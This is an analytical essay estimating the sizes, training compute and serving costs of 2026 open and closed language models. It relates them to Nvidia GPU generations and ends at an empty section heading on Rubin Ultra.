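Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, and Quartz (2026) reports that the company had never before opened a model this large. The sizes of the two DeepSeek models come from DeepSeek-AI's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) lists GLM-5.3-Flash, Nemotron-3.5-Super and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has a table of 51 billion parameters in which it looks up short sequences of tokens. The table adds a good deal to the memory a buyer needs but almost nothing to the compute.

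Developers have differed in how much they increased active parameters relative to total parameters. Moonshot AI's previous model had a trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). Within a year, the company nearly tripled the total and raised the active parameters by a slightly larger factor. DeepSeek-AI made V4-Pro 2.4 times as large as V3 but raised the active parameters by only a third.

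DeepSeek-AI trained its two V4 models, Pro and the smaller Flash, on almost the same amount of text with much the same methods, so comparing them gives some idea of what a larger model is good for. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, Pro's base model scores 55.2 and Flash's scores 30.1. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, they score 87.5 and 86.9. This suggests that extra size mostly adds knowledge, though Pro has more active parameters as well as more in total, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Flash also outscores the 671-billion-parameter V3.2 on most of the tests, with less than half its parameters.

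Both DeepSeek-AI and Moonshot trained their models to tolerate low precision. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and DeepSeek-V4 stores its routed experts in FP4. For now this saves DeepSeek only memory and bandwidth, because existing chips multiply FP4 by FP8 no faster than FP8 by FP8. DeepSeek-AI calculates that future hardware could multiply FP4 by FP8 a third more efficiently.

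### Designs that follow from particular machines

A.X K2, built for the Korean government's "sovereign AI" project, is the clearest case of hardware setting a model's size. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers had 512 B200 GPUs for about 70 days. They converted this into a fixed FLOP budget and chose the architecture to fit it. If the GPUs ran at 40% of their BF16 peak, the budget was about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train a model with 33 billion active parameters on 14 trillion tokens. Memory did not limit the model's size, since the training state needs only about an eighth of the cluster's HBM.

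DeepSeek-V4's design reflects a different constraint, the links between GPUs. In V3, each token could use experts on at most four servers, because the network between servers was slow. DeepSeek-AI dropped that limit in V4 and wrote software that divides each layer's experts into small groups. While a GPU computes one group, it receives the tokens for the next group and sends back the results of the previous one. Overlapping these steps made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as with good software that doesn't overlap them, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

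The transfers cost no extra time as long as they take less time than the arithmetic. For one token and one expert, *DeepSeek-V4* gives:

arithmetic = 6 × vector length × expert width

data moved = 3 × vector length (one byte per number on the way out, two on the way back)

The first divided by the second is twice the expert width, since the vector length cancels, or 6,144 operations per byte for V4-Pro. Each GPU in the GB200 rack can send 900 GB/s, enough to support 5.5 petaFLOP/s, slightly more than its FP8 peak of 5. An H100's outside network, at 50 GB/s, supports only 0.3 petaFLOP/s. For a Rubin GPU, Nvidia first announced 1.8 TB/s each way, enough for 11 petaFLOP/s, and now lists 1.5 TB/s, enough for 9.2. If Rubin does FP8 arithmetic at half its FP4 speed, its peak is 17.5 petaFLOP/s. Either bandwidth would then support between half and two-thirds of that peak, though real workloads rarely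 get much closer to peak than that.

DeepSeek-AI now asks chip makers to aim for this balance rather than keep adding bandwidth "unconditionally". Its main complaint in the V3 reports had been slow links.

Moonshot also seems to have limited the traffic between GPUs. According to the model card, each expert in Kimi K3 takes an input of 3,584 numbers, half the width of the rest of the model. If the GPUs exchange these shorter vectors, sending a token to 16 experts moves 57,344 numbers, the same as sending a token to eight experts in DeepSeek-V3.

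### Guessing the size of closed models

Elon Musk said in November 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 used a model with 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. Ibarra and colleagues list Claude Fable 5 and Gemini Pro among "multi-trillion parameter models", but cite no evidence for either. When executives don't give a figure, outsiders estimate a model's size from what they can observe. The best way to judge these methods is to test them on a model whose size is public, such as Kimi K3.

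Erdil's 2024 estimates of model size relied on price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists K3 at $15 per million output tokens. Anthropic charged the same for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Erdil put at 400 billion parameters, so an estimate based on price alone would have understated K3's size by a factor of seven. A careful estimate would correct for the fall in serving costs since 2024, but the size of the correction is hard to know because outsiders don't know which machine a company uses, how well it has tuned the software or what profit it makes.

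A model's output speed implies a maximum size, because the machine has to read the weights for every token. The same market study lists K3's output speed as 32.9 tokens per second, while *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives 62.0. On a GB200 rack at 4.25 bits per weight, these speeds would allow a model of up to 33 trillion and 17 trillion parameters, respectively. Both are far above K3's true size, because a provider that batches many users' requests together runs well below the maximum speed. The limit is also not strict, because a model that drafts several tokens ahead can exceed it.

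Other estimates start from the memory of the machines a lab is known to rent. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* argues that Anthropic's Mythos "plausibly targets" Google's Ironwood pods and might have 10 trillion parameters. The commenter also guesses 6 to 7 trillion for an OpenAI model code-named Spud, because Nvidia's racks hold 14 or 20 TB. This assumes that labs size their models to suit the machine. But Moonshot recommends systems of at least 64 linked accelerators for K3, so the same reasoning would have put K3 at more than twice its actual size.

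The commenters disagree about the size of an Ironwood pod. The first assumes it has 9,216 chips, or about 1,770 TB of memory. A comment under *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gives it 50 TB, the memory of 256 chips, and concludes that it suits models with tens of trillions of parameters. The memory figures differ 35-fold, but the two guesses about model size are fairly close, so the pod's size can't be what determines them.

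The number of active parameters is hard to guess even when the total is known. Before Moonshot published K3's model card, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reported an estimate of 50 billion active parameters. That is exactly the total of 2.8 trillion multiplied by 16/896, the fraction of experts that each token uses. The true number is 104 billion, because every token also passes through the attention layers, two shared experts and one dense layer.

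### Training compute

For open models with a published number of training tokens, the compute follows from the formula of six operations per active parameter and token.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
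| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 32 trillion | 2,460 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | 673 | 9.7 × 10^24 |

(The formula leaves out the arithmetic of attention and all reinforcement learning.)

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has four times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but its pretraining took about a quarter of the compute. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, it used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is less than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

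Estimates for the closed labs have been much higher. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Training resources have kept growing at roughly that rate. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 at just under $10 billion and estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. If training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year from Llama 3.1 405B, the largest in mid-2026 would have used between 6 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP.

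On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes his colleague Sam McCandlish as saying that some of the models used considerably less.

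Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 2.6 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. This limit covers all of training, including reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from McCandlish reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

Because the statement says "most", though, it would still be true if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5 as well, had used more, as the forecaster Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN. The statement also covers only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased ones in Kaplan's charts, from August, September and November, the last with a much lower pretraining loss. The statement may also not hold for other labs, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

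A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses a small part of Anthropic's budget. At the 400 teraFLOP/s that Meta got from each H100, it takes about 70 million GPU-hours, which cost roughly $200 million at $3 an hour. That is 2% of what You estimates Anthropic spent in one quarter. Even if Anthropic trained several models of that size at once, most of the money must have gone to serving users, experiments, or larger models that the statement doesn't cover.

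### From compute to size

Outsiders often turn a compute estimate into a model size by assuming a number of training tokens per active parameter. Rearranging the training formula gives:

active parameters = √(training compute ÷ (6 × tokens per active parameter))

Estimated model size grows with the square root of compute, so overestimating compute fourfold only doubles the size estimate. The assumed number of tokens affects the estimate just as much, and the assumed sparsity affects it more, because total parameters rise in direct proportion to sparsity. The table shows the sizes consistent with 10^26 FLOP.

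| Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Total at a sparsity of 8 | Total at a sparsity of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla) | 910 billion | 7.3 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 60 | 530 billion | 4.2 trillion | 16 trillion |
| 670 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 160 billion | 1.3 trillion | 4.7 trillion |

Anthropic's limit therefore rules out few of the sizes that outsiders have proposed. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered a guess for the active parameters of Claude Opus 4.x from 650 billion to 450 billion. Estimates of GPT-4 had the same problem. In Xu and colleagues' survey, they range from 0.4 to 1.8 trillion parameters, depending on whether the estimator assumed a dense model or a mixture of experts.

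### Algorithmic efficiency

Anthropic could keep advancing with modest training runs because developers learned to get more capability from each FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to reach in December 2025 would take under 2 × 10^25 FLOP a year later.

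Measuring this is difficult because a benchmark that separates one year's models is too easy for the next year's, so two models released a few years apart may have no useful test in common. Ho and colleagues built a statistical model that places all models and benchmarks on one scale by linking old and new models through the ones in between. They can then compare the compute of models that reached the same score at different times. Epoch AI's capability index uses this method.

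Such a comparison needs each model's training compute, which outsiders have to estimate for closed models. If those estimates have been too high for recent models in particular, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests, algorithms have improved faster than the comparison shows.

A single yearly rate also hides how much the gains depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, where mixtures of experts cut compute by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A lab with small training runs would then gain less from the same discovery, so large clusters would still matter even to a lab that improves mainly through better algorithms.

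Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, while compute remains "perhaps the most important resource". The post *My picture of the present in AI* had similarly guessed that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of overall progress. Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because it requires many experiments. For chip makers, this means a lab can buy several times more accelerators each year without making its models several times larger.

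### How far past the compute-optimal point?

Reiner Pope estimates that labs train models on about a hundred times as much data as the Chinchilla recommendation, assuming they spend equally on pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving. The model has to write many answers during reinforcement learning, so a smaller model makes that stage cheaper, as well as serving.

For pretraining and serving, the costs are:

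pretraining = 6 × active parameters × pretraining tokens

serving = 2 × active parameters × served tokens ÷ relative efficiency

Relative efficiency is how well the chips are used in serving compared with pretraining. Setting the two costs equal gives:

pretraining tokens = served tokens ÷ (3 × relative efficiency)

Decode uses a chip's arithmetic less efficiently than pretraining does. If decode is a third as efficient, that offsets its roughly threefold lower compute per token, and a lab should pretrain on as many tokens as it will serve. Under Pope's guess about traffic, that is 260 trillion tokens. If decode were as efficient as pretraining, the lab should pretrain on 86 trillion. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, these are 130 and 43 times the number of tokens Chinchilla recommends.

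Some of these inputs look good. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both have close to 100 billion active parameters. Open models are also trained on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, with 24 times as many for Kimi K2, 34 times for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 123 times for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek-AI trained its two V4 models on nearly the same amount of data. The argument predicts this for two models with equal traffic, whatever their sizes, but the more likely reason is that DeepSeek-AI had one collection of text and used nearly all of it for both.

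Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a questionable baseline, though, because DeepMind derived it from dense models. A mixture of experts has many more parameters than it uses for any one token, so its compute-optimal ratio of data to active parameters is probably higher. Nesov now assumes about 60 tokens per active parameter for a sparsity of 8. By that ratio, V4-Pro was trained on 11 times the optimal amount of data, instead of 34 times.

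The traffic figure is the weakest input. Pretraining a model with 100 billion active parameters on 260 trillion tokens takes 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds Anthropic's limit even before any reinforcement learning. Using 86 trillion tokens takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the limit. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore either have fewer active parameters than Pope assumed or trained on much less than 260 trillion tokens. That much text would also be hard to gather. DeepSeek-AI reports a collection of more than 32 trillion tokens, about an eighth as much, so a lab would have to repeat its data or generate more with models.

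It is also unclear whether labs divide their spending equally between training and serving. If the final training run of a typical Claude model costs $200 million or less, and Anthropic spends $10 billion a quarter, serving a popular model may well cost more than training it. Pope's argument would then imply that Anthropic should train its models for longer, unless it expects to replace them within a few months or prefers to use the compute for experiments. Pope is still right that labs train past Chinchilla's ratio, since every recent open model in the table has at least 20 times that ratio.

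### The models and the racks

The next table shows how much of each machine's memory the three largest open models would fill at 4.25 bits per weight. The last column is for a 10-trillion-parameter model, the size Nvidia uses in its projections for Rubin and the size guessed for Mythos.

| Machine | HBM | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max | Kimi K3 | 10 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
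| H200 server, 8 GPUs | 1.1 TB | 75% | 113% | 132% | 471% |
| B200 server, 8 GPUs | 1.4 TB | 59% | 89% | 103% | 369% |
| MI355X server, 8 GPUs | 2.3 TB | 37% | 55% | 65% | 231% |
| GB200 rack | 13.8 TB | 6% | 9% | 11% | 38% |
| GB300 or Rubin rack | 20.7 TB | 4% | 6% | 7% | 26% |

No open model comes close to filling a rack. With 80% of its memory usable, a Rubin rack could hold 31 trillion parameters, 11 times as many as Kimi K3 has. Seven of the ten models in the first table would take up less than 3% of the rack's memory. KV caches use much of the remaining space, but new models need smaller caches. With a million-token context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of V3.2's.

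The three models' weights are much closer in size to the memory of an eight-GPU server than to that of a rack. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fits in a server with H200s, Qwen3.8-Max fits in one with B200s but leaves little room for caches, and Kimi K3 is 3% too large for the B200 server. NVIDIA recommends "data-center-scale" computing for Qwen3.8-Max and demonstrates it on a GB300 rack, but it uses the rack for speed, since two servers would hold the weights comfortably. Developers who publish their weights have a reason to stay near this size, because many companies that might run the models own servers but not racks.

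## What each generation changed in the cost of training and serving

An hour on a Rubin GPU costs its owner almost twice as much as an hour on a GB200. In their July 2026 cost model, Ibarra and colleagues put the total cost of ownership at $1.84 per GPU-hour for the GB200 rack, $2.36 for the GB300 and $3.57 for Rubin. These figures include the hardware, electricity and data center. Rental prices also have to cover the owner's profit and the hours when the GPU isn't rented. Erdil, for example, assumed $3 an hour for an H200, which is older than all three.

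If SemiAnalysis' break-even ratio of 1.6 between the GB200 and the H100 in training still holds, an H100 costs roughly $1.15 an hour to own.

The next table shows these costs divided by what each GPU provides, again assuming that Rubin does FP8 arithmetic at half its FP4 speed.

| Ownership cost per hour | H100 | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | $1.15 | $1.84 | $2.36 | $3.57 |
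| 100 GB of HBM | $1.44 | $0.96 | $0.82 | $1.24 |
| 1 TB/s of HBM bandwidth | $0.34 | $0.23 | $0.30 | $0.19 |
| 1 petaFLOP/s of dense FP8 | $0.58 | $0.37 | $0.47 | $0.20 |

The GB300 made it cheaper to hold a model in memory but more expensive to read it and do the arithmetic. On Rubin, holding a model in memory costs about 50% more than on the GB300, but reading it costs 37% less and the arithmetic costs 57% less.

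### Cost per token

Ibarra and colleagues also calculated the cost of a million output tokens from DeepSeek-R1, using CoreWeave's test for Rubin. The table shows how many times cheaper Rubin's tokens were.

| Tokens per second per user | Compared with the GB200, 2025 software | Compared with the GB200, July 2026 software |
|---|---|---|
| Low speeds | a little over 2× | about 1.5× |
| 100 | | about 1.5× |
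| 150 | nearly 8× | |
| 200 | 5× | 3× |
| 250 | | 3× |

A Rubin GPU costs almost twice as much per hour, so it has to produce about 2.9 times as many tokens to make each one 1.5 times cheaper. The two columns differ because better software made the GB200's tokens roughly 1.4 times cheaper at low speeds and 1.7 times cheaper at 200 tokens per second. At ordinary speeds, updating the software on the old racks cut the cost per token by nearly as large a factor as moving to Rubin now does.

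Rubin's throughput at 300 tokens per second implies a cost of about $3.06 per million tokens. At that speed, a million tokens cost about five times as much on the GB300. At 350 tokens per second, which neither Blackwell rack can reach, a million tokens cost $4.18 on Rubin.

### Why faster answers cost more

Dwarkesh Patel opened his interview with Reiner Pope by asking about "fast mode", in which AI companies charge six times the price for 2.5 times the speed. Pope's main explanation was batch size. A simplified version of his equations shows how large the effect can be:

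time per pass = fixed time + batch × time per request

cost per token = machine cost per second × time per pass ÷ batch

The fixed time covers the weights and the links between GPUs, and the time per request covers each user's KV cache and arithmetic.

Ibarra and colleagues describe 150 tokens per second as about 50% faster than the current fast modes of leading models, so fast mode runs at around 100 tokens per second. Normal mode would then run at 40. With one token per pass, a pass takes 10 milliseconds in fast mode and 25 in normal mode. If the sixfold price reflects cost alone, the equations give a fixed time of 8.9 milliseconds per pass. That leaves 16.1 milliseconds for users' requests in normal mode and 1.1 in fast mode. Fast mode therefore makes 2.5 times as many passes per second with a batch one-fifteenth the size, so the machine produces one-sixth as many tokens per second and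 each one costs six times as much.

Patel also asked whether a customer could pay 100 times as much for far greater speed. In this example they could not, because every pass takes at least the fixed time. That limits speed to 112 tokens per second, only 12% above fast mode. To go faster, the provider would need a faster machine, more GPUs reading the weights in parallel or a method that drafts several tokens ahead.

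A cheap "slow mode" would also save little, because a larger batch saves only on the fixed time. According to the blogger jianyuh's reading notes on the lecture, normal service already runs at the lowest possible cost. In the example, its cost is still 56% above that minimum, but a larger batch needs more memory as well as more time. A GB200 takes 24 milliseconds to read all its HBM once, so if a normal pass spends most of its 25 milliseconds reading, the memory is nearly full.

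A sixfold price for a fast mode appears reasonable. In SemiAnalysis' May 2026 test of DeepSeek-R1 on the GB200 rack, raising each user's speed from 60 to 150 tokens per second cut throughput per GPU 5.7-fold, while going from 25 to 60 cut it only 1.3-fold. Higher speed reduces throughput more when the machine is already near its limit, so a provider that moves to Rubin could charge much less for the same fast mode.

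### Active parameters, total parameters and context

The cost of a token has three main parts, and each depends on a different feature of the model. The table estimates them for DeepSeek-V3 in FP8, with a batch of 1,000 and a context of 100,000 tokens per user. The estimates assume the GPUs run at their full rated speed, so real costs are higher. The H100 estimates also exclude the effect of the slow network between servers.

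| Cents per million output tokens | Depends on | H100 | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by the weights | Active parameters | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Reading the weights | Total parameters ÷ batch | 6.4 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Reading the KV caches | Context length | 67 | 45 | 57 | 36 |

At this context length, total parameters have little effect on cost. Doubling DeepSeek-V3's total parameters would make a token on Rubin cost about 9% more, while doubling the context length would make it cost about 90% more. With contexts of 1,000 tokens, the KV caches would cost less than half a cent on Rubin, and total parameters would affect the cost most.

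(Attention also does arithmetic on the cache. In DeepSeek-V3, at 100,000 tokens, this takes roughly 20 times as many operations as multiplying by the weights. The GPU can do much of it while reading the cache, so the table leaves it out.)

Large batches reduce the cost of serving models with many total parameters, which is a strong reason to build sparse models. In an experiment Pope cited from *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters performed as well as a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters. The sparse model needs far more memory but only 28% of the arithmetic per token. Apart from the extra memory, Pope considered this kind of tradeoff "a pure win" for a provider with enough users to fill the larger batches. He cautioned that the experiment used an older type of mixture of experts, so the exact ratio is out of date.

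Some providers charge for long contexts directly. According to Patel, Google charged 50% more for Gemini 3.1 on requests with over 200,000 tokens. Pope used this price step to estimate the size of Gemini's KV cache. He assumed that reading the cache takes as long as the arithmetic at exactly 200,000 tokens:

KV bytes per token = active parameters ÷ (300 × context length)

If the model has 100 billion active parameters, which is a guess, this gives a cache of about 1,700 bytes per token, compared with 70,000 in DeepSeek-V3. By the same formula, reading DeepSeek-V3's cache takes longer than the arithmetic beyond about 1,800 tokens. Pope thought 1,700 bytes plausible if many layers share one cache. The estimate assumes that Google's price step is at the context length where reading the cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic, but Pope said the two might only roughly coincide.

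Tokens that the model writes also cost more than tokens that it reads. jianyuh gives a typical ratio of five to one, and attributes it to prefill spreading each read of the weights over many more tokens.

Storing the cache of an idle conversation also costs money. DeepSeek-V3's cache for a 100,000-token conversation takes up 7 GB, and keeping it in a GB200's HBM costs about 7 cents an hour. Recomputing it takes roughly 15 to 30 seconds on one GPU and costs about a cent, so deleting it is cheaper if the conversation stays idle for more than about ten minutes. Moving it to slower memory is better still. jianyuh suggests that the storage periods some providers sell, five minutes and one hour, correspond to flash memory and hard disks. Users pay about a tenth of the normal price for cached input.

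### The cost of a 10^26-FLOP training run

Training has no impatient users, so its cost mostly depends on the price of arithmetic:

cost = (total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × share of peak achieved × 3,600)) × cost per GPU-hour

The next table applies this to 10^26 FLOP, the limit Anthropic disclosed for most of its 2026 models. It assumes FP8 throughout, 40% of dense peak speed on every machine and the ownership costs above. It covers one successful run and excludes staff, data, experiments, failed runs and idle time.

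| GPU | Dense FP8 petaFLOP/s | GPU-hours | Cost | GPUs needed to finish in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.98 | 35.1 million | $40 million | 24,400 |
| GB200 | 5 | 13.9 million | $26 million | 9,600 |
| GB300 | 5 | 13.9 million | $33 million | 9,600 |
| Rubin | 17.5 | 4.0 million | $14 million | 2,800 |

On these numbers, Rubin cuts training costs by almost half compared with the GB200 and by more than half compared with the GB300. But the assumption that every GPU reaches 40% of its peak favors Rubin. Its FP8 peak is 3.5 times the GB300's, but it trained only 1.4 to 2 times as fast in the MLPerf tests.

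A Rubin GPU costs 1.51 times as much per hour as a GB300, so it has to train 1.51 times as fast to break even. The run would cost $35 million on Rubin at a speedup of 1.4, which is 8% more than on the GB300, and $25 million at a speedup of 2, which is 24% less. The twofold speedup was for DeepSeek-V3, so large mixture-of-experts models are probably near the cheaper end of this range. Better software could lower the cost further.

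The GB300 looks poor in this table because its extra arithmetic is in FP4. It would be cheaper than the GB200 if it ran 1.6 times as fast, its best MLPerf speedup over that chip. FP4 training would also lower Rubin's cost, if developers can keep the rounding errors small enough in long runs.

The earlier estimate of $200 million for a run of this size is five times the H100 figure here. FP8 accounts for a factor of about two, and the gap between the rental price and the ownership cost accounts for the rest.

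Epoch AI's estimates imply much higher figures for 2026. In 2024 it estimated that the hardware and energy for GPT-4's final training run had cost about $40 million. It also found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs far less than $1 billion, even at rental prices. Anthropic's disclosure has too many exceptions to refute the projection, but it shows that a developer can release competitive models without following the trend.

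Final training runs are a small part even of research spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, mostly on experiments and other work besides the final training runs of released models. Cheaper arithmetic helps with those experiments even if the lab doesn't use it to train a larger model.

### Memory prices and Nvidia's prices

Memory became much more expensive during 2026, and the ownership costs above predate some of the increase. Constantin (2026) reports in *Micron's revenue quadrupled* that the memory maker took in $41 billion in one quarter, four times as much as a year earlier. HBM4 for Nvidia and Google helped push its gross margin above 81%, so production costs were less than a fifth of what customers paid.

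Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (August 2026) reported that prices for servers shipped from early 2027 would rise by more than 15% in many cases. The increase depends on the GPU generation and the amount of memory. If buying the hardware makes up three-quarters of the cost of ownership, a 15% price increase raises Rubin's cost of ownership from $3.57 to about $3.97 an hour.

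The large CPU memory in a Rubin rack makes it good at storing long conversations, but also makes its cost more sensitive to memory prices than that of its predecessors. A Rubin rack can have up to 75 TB of memory, counting both HBM and CPU memory, compared with about 38 TB in a GB300 rack and 31 TB in a GB200 rack. Each $10 increase in the price per gigabyte adds about $750,000 to the cost of a full Rubin rack, or 24 cents per GPU-hour over five years.

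At most a quarter of what customers pay Nvidia covers the cost of memory. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress reported a gross margin of 75%, so all of Nvidia's production costs, including memory, came to a quarter of its revenue. Server makers may buy more memory separately. Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and expected the margin to fall to 71 or 72% around the end of 2026, then settle at 72 to 73% in the next fiscal year as price increases took effect. The margin was still 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October, according to NVIDIA. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, also links the company's new pricing strategy to rising costs.

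Nvidia's margins suggest that it is raising prices by more than its costs have risen, whereas Fortune's article interprets the price increases as a sign that Nvidia can't absorb the cost of memory. Suppose a system cost Nvidia $25 to make and sold for $100. If the price rises to $115 and the margin settles at 72.5%, the system now costs about $32 to make, so the price has risen by $15 and the cost by only $7. This is only a rough guide, since the 15% refers to complete servers and Nvidia's mix of products is changing. Kress expected supply to fall short of demand at least until early 2028, so customers may be paying for scarcity as well as for memory.

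### Power

Rubin racks also need much more power. Ibarra and colleagues' figures for cost and for throughput per megawatt together imply about 3.4 kilowatts per Rubin GPU, or 240 kilowatts per rack, including cooling and other overhead. Nvidia's MLPerf results for Kimi K3 imply a similar 3.2 kilowatts per GPU. Nvidia's figure for the GB200 rack was 120 kilowatts, which covers only the rack itself.

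Electricity is still a small part of the cost. At an illustrative price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a data center that draws one gigawatt all year pays about $700 million. Kress put Nvidia's potential revenue from equipping such a data center at $18 billion with Hopper, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Five years of electricity would cost less than a tenth of the Vera Rubin figure.

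Power matters more as a limit on how many GPUs an operator can run. If a data center can't get more than a gigawatt, racks that produce twice as many tokens per megawatt double the number of tokens the site can sell. That makes Rubin attractive even for work where its tokens are only 1.5 times cheaper. Rubin can run on coolant as warm as 45°C, so a data center built for it may not need chillers, but Ibarra and colleagues gave all the racks the same cooling overhead because most data centers have to house several kinds of machine.

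Kress also told investors that Rubin delivers 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt at 1/35 of the cost per token. If both figures are for the same task, a megawatt of Rubin must cost less than a megawatt of GB300s. But according to Nvidia's revenue figures, the equipment for each gigawatt costs 60% more with Rubin than with Blackwell. Ibarra and colleagues likewise found that Rubin's advantage is slightly smaller per dollar than per megawatt.

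### Which model sizes became affordable

To compare the generations, suppose a provider gives every user 100 tokens per second at a context of 100,000 tokens, so each pass takes 10 milliseconds. Suppose also that half of that time goes to reading the weights, stored at 4.25 bits each, and the other half to reading KV caches as compact as DeepSeek-V3's.

| Machine | Largest model | Requests per pass | Cost per million output tokens |
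|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server, 8 GPUs | 250 billion parameters | 19 | $1.34 |
| GB200 rack | 5.4 trillion | 411 | $0.89 |
| GB300 rack | 5.4 trillion | 411 | $1.15 |
| Rubin rack | 13 trillion | 1,000 | $0.71 |

(The costs assume full memory bandwidth, no delay on the links and a machine that is always busy. Real costs would be several times higher.)

The biggest change came with the GB200 rack, which could serve a model more than 20 times as large as the H100 server, at two-thirds the cost per token. Most of the increase in size comes from nine times as many GPUs reading the weights together. Spreading a larger model over many H100 servers, as DeepSeek did, would make 100 tokens per second very hard to reach.

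The GB300 has the same bandwidth as the GB200 but a higher price, so it didn't make larger models affordable at this speed. Its extra memory is worth the higher price only when users accept slower answers. Rubin can serve a model 2.4 times as large as the GB200 can, at a cost per token about 20% lower.

Training costs changed much less. Even at theoretical peak, a FLOP on Rubin is only 2.8 times cheaper than on the H100. With a fixed number of training tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of model size, so the same budget trains a model only 1.7 times as large. The hardware has therefore raised the model size a lab can afford to serve far more than the size it can afford to train. Labs can take advantage of this by making models sparser, which adds total parameters without adding much training compute. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about half the size that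 a GB200 rack could serve under these assumptions.

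## 2027 and after: the published roadmaps and their revisions

Nvidia describes its machines two to three years before they ship because buyers need that long to prepare. In March 2025, Jensen Huang showed a rack for 2027 that would draw 600 kilowatts, five times as much as the GB200 rack. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*, he told the audience that customers have to plan land and power two to three years ahead.

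Suppliers use the roadmap too. In his March 2026 keynote (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026), Huang told them that Nvidia needed much more capacity for both copper and optical links. By November, Shilov reports, Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion. Finance chief Colette Kress said the supply agreements run to the end of the decade (Kerravala, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, 2026). A late change to a machine therefore affects many companies that have already built factories or data centers for it.

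### The yearly schedule

Nvidia has alternated between new designs and updates, although Huang promised a "brand new architecture" every year. The new designs were Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. The H200 of 2023 and the GB300 of 2025 were updates that mainly added memory. Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027, is another update, but Nvidia also intended it to double the silicon in each GPU.

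The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026) traces how far ahead Nvidia's roadmap reached. Nvidia extended it to 2027 in June 2024, and in March 2025 to 2028, when the next architecture, Feynman, is due. In March 2026 Huang added details but no further year, so customers could see two years ahead instead of three.

### Rubin Ultra and its names

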